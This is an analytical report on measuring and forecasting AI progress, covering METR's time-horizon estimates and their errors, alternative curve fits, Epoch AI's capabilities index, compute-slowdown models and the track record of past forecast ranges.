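The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He added that intervals had usually extended about a factor of 2 in either direction and were getting wider as the strongest models approached the limits of the task suite.

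Later that month METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the range for Opus 4.5 to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, around an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. The estimates for other models changed more.

| Model | First suite, minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
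|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |

Most of the new estimates lie inside the old intervals, but the one for GPT-4 does not. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raised estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, though the AI models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the two suites measure slightly different things.

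METR then found a mistake in its fitting code. The code multiplied the sum above by 10 and subtracted β², which penalised steep curves and made every fit a little too flat. Such penalties, known as regularisation, often help with small datasets, but there was no good reason to use one here. Flattening the curve lengthens the estimated horizon of a strong model, because most of the suite's tasks are shorter than that horizon. For example, if a model passes 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 5.7 hours with a β of 0.8 and 10 hours with a β of 0.6. For weak models, flattening the curve shortens the estimated horizon.

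When METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose slightly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the corrected interval for the 50% horizon as 5 to 66 hours.

### Saturation

The upper end of that interval is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, none of which exceeds 30 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper bound on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. When a bootstrap resample leaves out several of the long tasks it failed, the fitted curve declines very little over the range of the data, and the 50% point moves far beyond that range. The lower end does not have this problem because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks.

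Measured human times are also scarcest among the long tasks. METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon plot, with a warning about measurements above 16 hours. It added no further points from that task suite. By August, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without an estimate. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, but it also publishes only estimates it is confident in, and a model that solves nearly every task does not yield one. A forecaster who fits a trend only to models with estimates may therefore leave out some of the most capable ones.

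METR's next measure, the expenditure horizon, is in dollars, so it cannot extend the series of time horizons. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on a person would achieve the same improvement. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR's estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

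Kinniment and colleagues brought back the time-horizon plot in an update on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. It also reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. When AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff considered none of them useful. The new plot gives forecasters a longer scale, but joining it to the old one risks the same kind of shift as the move to Time Horizon 1.1.

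### Curve shape, public tasks and human times

In March 2026, METR tested how much its modelling choices affected the results, focusing on Opus 4.6 because the data constrain its curve least.

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail trivial ones. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve. METR tested this effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. METR also tried other curves, including some with thicker tails and some with no fixed shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

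About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers might have trained on them. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The drop more likely shows that four or five tasks can move a 50% horizon by several hours.

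The published intervals omit the error in human task times. METR compared engineers who completed the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. When task lengths are noisy, the longest tasks tend to be ones whose length someone has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

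METR estimated the size of this bias with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed as the noise increased, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The corrected horizon was 25 to 40% lower than the original estimate for Opus 4.6 and about the same for models before Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is fragile, because in METR's simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

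| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published | 14 h 30 min |
| After the regularisation correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min |

The corrected figures all fall within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, but they cluster near its lower end. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

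*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis from November, reached similar conclusions about the human times. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. METR discards failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that could not be tested without more data from METR.

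### What repeated attempts and human times reveal

METR has well over 1,000 results per model, from at least six attempts at each of 228 tasks. These results contain much less information than their number suggests, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Drew Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, with success probabilities given by the fitted curve, a model's attempts at a given task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. In the data, they did so 83% of the time.

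In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had a 50% pass rate, the correlation between two attempts at the same task would be about two-thirds, and six attempts would give only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. More attempts per task would narrow the uncertainty range very little, while more tasks would help much more. METR's bootstrap accounts for this correlation by resampling whole tasks and task families. Treating every attempt as an independent observation would make the range far too narrow.

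The agreement arises partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results and related it to human time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time is a poor predictor of difficulty in that range. Outside it, difficulty is roughly linear in the logarithm of human time. In tests on task families left out of the fit, their estimates scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, with most of the improvement coming from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

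Where task difficulty hardly changes with task length, a small change in a model's pass rate causes a large change in its estimated horizon. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. This sensitivity may also be why the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% when METR changed its tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's series is thus a good index of ability on these tasks, even where the values in minutes are doubtful. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship between task length and difficulty should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, horizons will jump without an unusual gain in ability.

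### Separating measurement error from growth

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a true time horizon that follows a random walk with drift μ and shocks n(t) of volatility K. The estimate is z(t) = y(t) + u(t), where the error u(t) has variance s². The measured log-increment is then

z(t) − z(t−1) = μ + n(t) + u(t) − u(t−1)

If the errors are independent of one another and of the growth shocks, the variances add up to K² + 2s². The next increment contains −u(t), so an overestimate enlarges one increment and shrinks the next. Neighbouring increments therefore have a covariance of −s² and a correlation of

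−s² / (K² + 2s²)

This is zero without measurement error and approaches −½ when measurement error accounts for nearly all the movement.

A 95% interval of a factor of 2 either way corresponds to an s of 0.35. With a yearly volatility of 0.5, the measured yearly increments have a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, twice the true one, and a correlation of −0.25. A forecaster who takes that variance for growth volatility lets the errors accumulate as if each were permanent. In reality, a forecast of the true horizon τ years ahead, from m yearly log-increments, contains the errors of only two estimates, the first and the last:

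variance of error = K²A + s² × [(1 + τ/m)² + (τ/m)²]

For a five-year forecast from ten years of data, measurement error raises the forecast variance only from 1.88 to 2.19. If the variances are known, the 90% range widens from a factor of 9.5 to a factor of 11 above and below the central forecast. Treating the measured variance as growth volatility widens it to a factor of 24.

Measuring more often makes the mistake worse, because each true shock becomes smaller while the error stays the same size. The table shows the range this forecaster would report from the same ten years of data, both when all errors are independent and when 70% of their variance is shared by every model. The correct range is about a factor of 11 in every case.

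| Time between estimates | Independent errors | 70% of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 24 | 13 |
| Six months | 50 | 17 |
| Three months | 150 | 28 |

Measurement errors are probably mostly shared between models. Kwa and colleagues point out that a set of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so the errors are highly correlated between models and the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. METR's move to new evaluation software gives a rough estimate of the error that is not shared. METR measured five models on the same tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0. The log changes have a standard deviation of 0.27, which implies an error of about 0.19 in each measurement. The variance of that error is about 30% of the variance of a typical interval. With only five models this estimate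 is imprecise, and it is probably somewhat low because a new set of tasks would also favour some models over others.

A forecaster can overcorrect for measurement error. Suppose models share 70% of the error variance, and measured yearly increments have a variance of 0.325. Subtracting 2s² = 0.25, with s taken from the published intervals, leaves 0.075, which implies a volatility of 0.27 instead of the true 0.5. The five-year range shrinks to a factor of 4.7 either way, when it should be 11. With quarterly estimates, the subtraction gives a negative variance. METR computes each model's interval separately, so the intervals do not show how much error two models share. Redrawing the same tasks for all models at once would show it.

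Measurement error makes the correlation between neighbouring increments negative, so that correlation is a weak check for it. With ten increments, the correlation's standard error is about 0.3, as large as the effect. Shocks that carry over between periods, as Farmer and Lafond found in technology costs, make the correlation positive and can hide the effect of measurement error. Real deviations from a trend line that fade within a period also make it negative. Repeated measurements of the same model are better evidence because growth cannot affect them.

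Measurement error also changes where a forecast should start. With independent errors of 0.35 and quarterly estimates, the best estimate of the current level gives equal weight to the latest measurement and the value predicted from earlier ones. If a new model's measured horizon is twice the predicted one, the forecast should start about 40% above the prediction. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies an error of about 0.66, which reduces the weight on the latest measurement to 22% and the increase to about 17%.

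An error common to all models, such as a consistent mistake in timing people, cancels out of every increment, so it can't be detected from the history. It doesn't affect forecasts of METR's next estimate on the same tasks, but it fully affects forecasts of when AI will be able to do work that takes people a month. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift all horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that moves the date of reaching any given horizon by about five months. If such an error has a standard deviation that large, which is a pessimistic assumption, the one-year range widens from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 5 either way, and the five-year range from 9.5 to 14, so leaving the error out distorts short-range forecasts most.

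Errors that depend on task length are harder to handle because they change the estimated growth rate. The adjustment for noisy human times lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changes GPT-5's, which is about 3 hours. With the adjustment, the time horizon doubled every four and a half months between August 2025 and February 2026, compared with every three months without it. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Since GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, the same adjustment only reduces growth from a factor of about 6 per year to about 5. The estimated growth rate is least reliable over the last few models, which forecasters watch most closely for signs of a structural break.

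## Choosing the shape of the capability curve

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but other curves fit them about as well. A range calculated from the line accounts for errors in its slope but not for the possibility that a line is the wrong shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) measures how much the choice of curve matters.

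### Four curves through the same results

Moss used an item response model, a standard tool for comparing students who sat different exams. Each AI system has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. A task's difficulty is modeled as rising with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it, with a random amount added for each task. Moss estimated the difficulties, the abilities and the trend together, which made it easy to swap one trend for another, whereas METR estimates horizons first and then fits a line to them.

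If ability rises in a straight line over time, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1). With a quadratic curve, growth keeps speeding up. A power law can speed up or slow down, and the data favoured speeding up. A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. Moss scored the four curves on how well they predicted results left out of the fit one at a time. The scores differed by about 6 points at most, too little to show which curve is best. This is a weak test of the curve's shape, because when one result is left out, the same system's other results stay in the data.

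The forecasts differ much more. The table shows the average date when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The 125-year horizon is linked to the automated coder in AI Futures' forecasts.

| Curve | One month (95% range) | 125 years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
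| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

For the 125-year horizon, the average dates of the linear and quadratic curves are 31 months apart, which is more than the 28-month width of the linear curve's 95% range. Giving equal weight to the three growing curves produces a standard deviation of about 17 months, compared with 7 months for the linear curve alone. Differences between the curves account for about three-fifths of the variance at this horizon and just under half at the one-month horizon, where the curves have had less time to separate. This mixture still leaves out the saturating curve.

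Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contain almost no information about it. Moss considers all the ranges too narrow because they treat human task times as known.

Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out in the discussion that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, their scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The older systems add a visible kink, which a single smooth curve fits poorly.

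The discussion also affected the forecasts for 80% reliability. A system may have an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length but a much lower chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. The linear curve reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability in February 2029 for average tasks and in October 2030 for random ones. Moss first thought that METR's published figures referred to average tasks and overstated ability about tenfold. METR replied that its curves include all tasks of each length and so are closer to the figure for random tasks, and Moss accepted that the original description was wrong.

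The size of the correction is still uncertain. For one recent system, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. A statistician who works with METR also built a Bayesian model for random tasks and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's figure was low because the model pools tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length was only estimated, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. The two Bayesian models' horizons for random tasks differ by a factor of ten or more, which is over a year of growth at a 4.3-month doubling time.

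### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) defend a saturating curve like Moss's. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they argued in February that a plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, after which absolute growth slows, was in June 2025.

They also proposed an explanation. Reasoning models are models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. In the hypothesis of Ge and colleagues, the abilities of the underlying base models levelled off around then, and reasoning training produced a second, temporary rise:

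horizon = γ₁ × base(t) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(t))

Both base(t) and reasoning(t) are S-curves, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points looks roughly exponential for a long time. Each technology contributes exponential growth before its inflection and almost none afterwards, so the growth rate falls as each technology matures. Growth stops after the last one matures unless a new technology arrives.

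Ge and colleagues' evidence for the S-curve over the exponential was its smaller squared error, 27 against 340. But the errors are in minutes, so the longest horizons dominate. Missing a 162-minute horizon by 10% adds about 260 to the sum of squares, while giving GPT-2 a horizon of 5 minutes when METR measured about 2 seconds adds only 25. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR fitted its line to logarithms, and that all their tests use the same data as the fit.

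Later results count against the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when METR's horizons were around 100 minutes, would imply a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, and the low end of its interval was 5 hours. The change of task suite explains only part of the gap, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

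The two-part model is harder to test on time horizons because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, and by then METR's task suite could no longer measure the best models. On the ECI, the best score among reasoning models rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. METR's assessment of Anthropic found faster gains up to October 2026, when the two-part model predicts slowing growth. A plateau in 2026 therefore looks wrong, at least for tasks that are easy to check.

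The claim about base models does not fit the ECI well either. The best score among models without reasoning training rose only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then 10 points by February 2025, so these models were improving faster around the time they were supposed to level off. But the general idea can always be made to fit by adding a new technology. If AI systems that help with research count as a third S-curve, the theory is compatible with the faster gains of 2026. A forecast of a plateau then depends on a judgement that no further breakthrough is coming.

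### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

To put models and benchmarks on one scale, Ho and colleagues use the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope for the benchmark, and σ the S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model two units above scores 98%, so the same gain in capability moves the score less and less.

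The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer scores, then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values. Predictions stay the same if every C and D shifts by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes shrink to match, so they fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI then rescales the result to the points used in its published index.

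The fit does not use the models' dates, so the method does not force the scores onto a straight line. The scores do depend on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, and the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

### The break in 2024

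Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new highest score. It compared fitting one straight line to those 17 scores with fitting two lines that meet at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

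Two lines scored better than one, with a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4, which favours them by a factor of about 6. They also beat one line in about 80% of bootstrap samples. The date and size of the speed-up are much less certain, with 90% ranges of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size.

Reasoning models do not fit as the cause of the April 2024 speedup, because the first one came out five months later. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, dates the faster growth in time horizons to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without reasoning training are on the faster trend. Training on human feedback does not fit either, because OpenAI was already using it in 2022.

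A later Epoch AI study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, tested it on the observations that followed, then added one observation and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the separate lines, because reasoning models did not yet exist.

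The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their training at this kind of task, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so they are less independent than they look. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons may come from a shared flaw in measurement.

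### A break or a run of good years

If shocks are permanent, a few good years in a row raise the level just as a higher growth rate would. Suppose the ECI follows a random walk with constant drift. A volatility of 0.5 in the logarithm of the time horizon corresponds to about 3.6 ECI points a year, at 5 points per doubling. The difference in average growth between the 2.3 years before April 2024 and the 1.6 years after it would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points a year. The observed difference is 7.1 points a year, a little under two standard deviations. Chance would produce a rise that large about 3% of the time at a date fixed in advance. Epoch AI picked the date that fitted best, so the probability of finding such a rise by chance is considerably higher.

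One early shock can also help create a break. GPT-4 raised the record by 7 points in March 2023, and the record rose by less than 1 point over the next 11 months. When a model is released well ahead of the others and the record stalls while they catch up, growth looks slow until the stall ends and fast afterwards.

Tests for acceleration also give false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. On the real data, it estimated the 2024 speed-up at 1.95 times, just short of their threshold of 2.

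The most direct way to tell the explanations apart is to wait for more data. After a run of good shocks, growth returns to the old rate from a higher level, while after a break it stays fast. In Epoch AI's September data, the record rose 9.4 points in the nine months from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to mid-August 2026. The old rate would have added 6.1 points and the new one 11.3. With a volatility of 3.6 points a year, this favours the new rate by only about 1.5 to 1. Nine months is too short because the two forecasts are still too close together relative to the noise.

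Other kinds of data can help sooner. A change in how developers train models should speed up progress at several developers at about the same time, while a lucky project helps only one. A real change should also appear on tasks that developers did not train for, which is why the WeirdML result matters. Evidence about what caused the faster growth can also help a forecaster judge how long it will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

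### Faster progress at Anthropic

When METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, it had evidence about causes. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR called this figure uncertain. The models mostly worked as assistants and could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important stages of training.

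The case for a new growth rate, rather than one large jump, depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that on public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that an unusually large training run might have caused that step, in which case later models would fall back towards the slower pace. The unreleased models point to a steeper slope. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, is higher, at 1.9 times, because it includes the unreleased models.

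The Indian Express lists three such models, whose training runs ended between July and October. Three models from one developer over a few months are weak evidence for a lasting change. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes could show others how to go faster.

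METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. About a fifth of Anthropic's gain also came from closing a gap with OpenAI. In Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best public model rose 15.6 points between the end of September 2025 and June 2026, while the best model from any developer rose 12.5. A forecaster should be cautious about applying the doubled rate to the whole field.

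### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived the shape of the curve from a cause instead of fitting one to past horizons. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms thus work like extra compute. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

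dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when it grows more slowly, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow in step. Adding the contributions of compute and algorithms then gives

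growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where growth is measured in logarithms and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They treat time horizons and OpenAI's research compute as having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must also have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. A seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

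Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The horizons, most of them inferred from benchmark scores, rose roughly in a straight line with compute on logarithmic axes. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so ten times the compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

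The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% arrives seven years later than the trend alone implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its remaining growth falls in the slow period. If growth runs at half speed, each doubling that remains when the slowdown starts takes seven months longer. If ε falls as compute grows, as the flattening suggests, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% would come seven years late instead of two.

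The proportional relationship, and therefore the forecast, holds only while compute is what limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues leave both human and AI researchers out of the equation for A, and state that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more compute.

Recent evidence casts doubt on the model's premise of a constant rate, because growth in time horizons sped up in 2024 with no matching change in the growth of training compute. METR's account of Anthropic also describes faster progress that comes mostly from AI assistance. This evidence doesn't clearly refute the model, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and the model also depends on compute for experiments.

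In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the model and give it about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, provided OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. By the same equation, if compute growth halved from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, AI would have to raise the growth of effective research labour to about 5.5-fold a year to keep horizons on their old trend.

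Anthropic employees told METR in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and individual speed does not translate directly into company-wide progress. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

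## How published forecast ranges have fared

Most published ranges for AI progress are for future dates, so nobody can check them yet. Enough have resolved since 2021 to compare with outcomes, and some of those were too high. There are fewer independent tests than resolved forecasts, because many forecasters predicted the same few quantities.

### Coverage and scoring

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's ranges. If the ranges claim 90%, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside. Coverage alone is a poor way to rank forecasters, because a range from zero to infinity never misses. A proper score is a scoring rule under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For a 90% range from L to U, the interval score is

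(U − L) + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster raises U by a small amount d. The score gets worse by d for certain and better by 20d if the outcome is above U. The two effects balance when the outcome has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding U, so the best choice for U is the true 95th percentile. The same argument puts L at the 5th percentile.

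For example, one forecaster predicts that a quantity will grow 3- to 8-fold next year, and another predicts 1.5- to 16-fold. On the natural-log scale, the ranges are 0.98 and 2.37 wide. If growth is fivefold, both ranges contain the result, and the narrow one gets the better (lower) score. If growth is tenfold, the narrow range misses by 0.22 and scores 0.98 + 20 × 0.22 = 5.4, while the wide one still scores 2.37.

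If five independent 90% ranges are accurate, the chance of two or more misses is 8%, so two misses are only weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Twenty forecasts are not much better. Accurate 90% ranges would miss two of the twenty on average, but a forecaster whose ranges contain only 80% of outcomes still has about a one in five chance of missing two or fewer.

Forecasts that resolve in the same year are also affected by the same shocks. If the errors of five forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance of two or more misses rises only from 8% to about 11%, but the chance of three or more rises from 0.9% to about 4%. Misses therefore cluster, and a forecaster may look well calibrated for years before missing several outcomes at once.

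### Contests on benchmark scores

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts with the results on 30 June 2022. On MATH, which consists of competition problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the predicted distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and slower than forecast on recognising deliberately altered images.

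The MATH forecast was too low because a single model, Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50% on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, which could explain some of the misses. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his range for MMLU would have contained the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The Samotsvety forecasting group, which had no such limit, had put a MATH score of 50% at around its 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

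Forecasters who had seen Minerva did better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the 2023 results were at the 41st percentile of his own July 2022 forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right but missed MMLU again by a wide margin.

Steinhardt also examined a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, predicted benchmark scores for 2024. By August 2023, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts, the figures were 15% and 30%. All four would have been about 5% if the ranges had been wide enough. Steinhardt's median for MATH was almost the same as the experts', 80.7% compared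 with 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% instead of 95%, which lowered the chance that the score would exceed it from 15% to 7%.

### A hindcast of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues tested a straight-line forecast by fitting it only to data from before September 2024, a cutoff they chose to be as unfavourable as possible. All the models that set new records after that date were reasoning models. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and adding the sparse data from before 2023 slowed the fitted growth and made the underestimate larger. A single hindcast from a date chosen this way can show whether a forecast was too high or too low, but not how often a forecast range contains the outcome. The hindcast of 53 technologies, by comparison, had thousands of forecasts.

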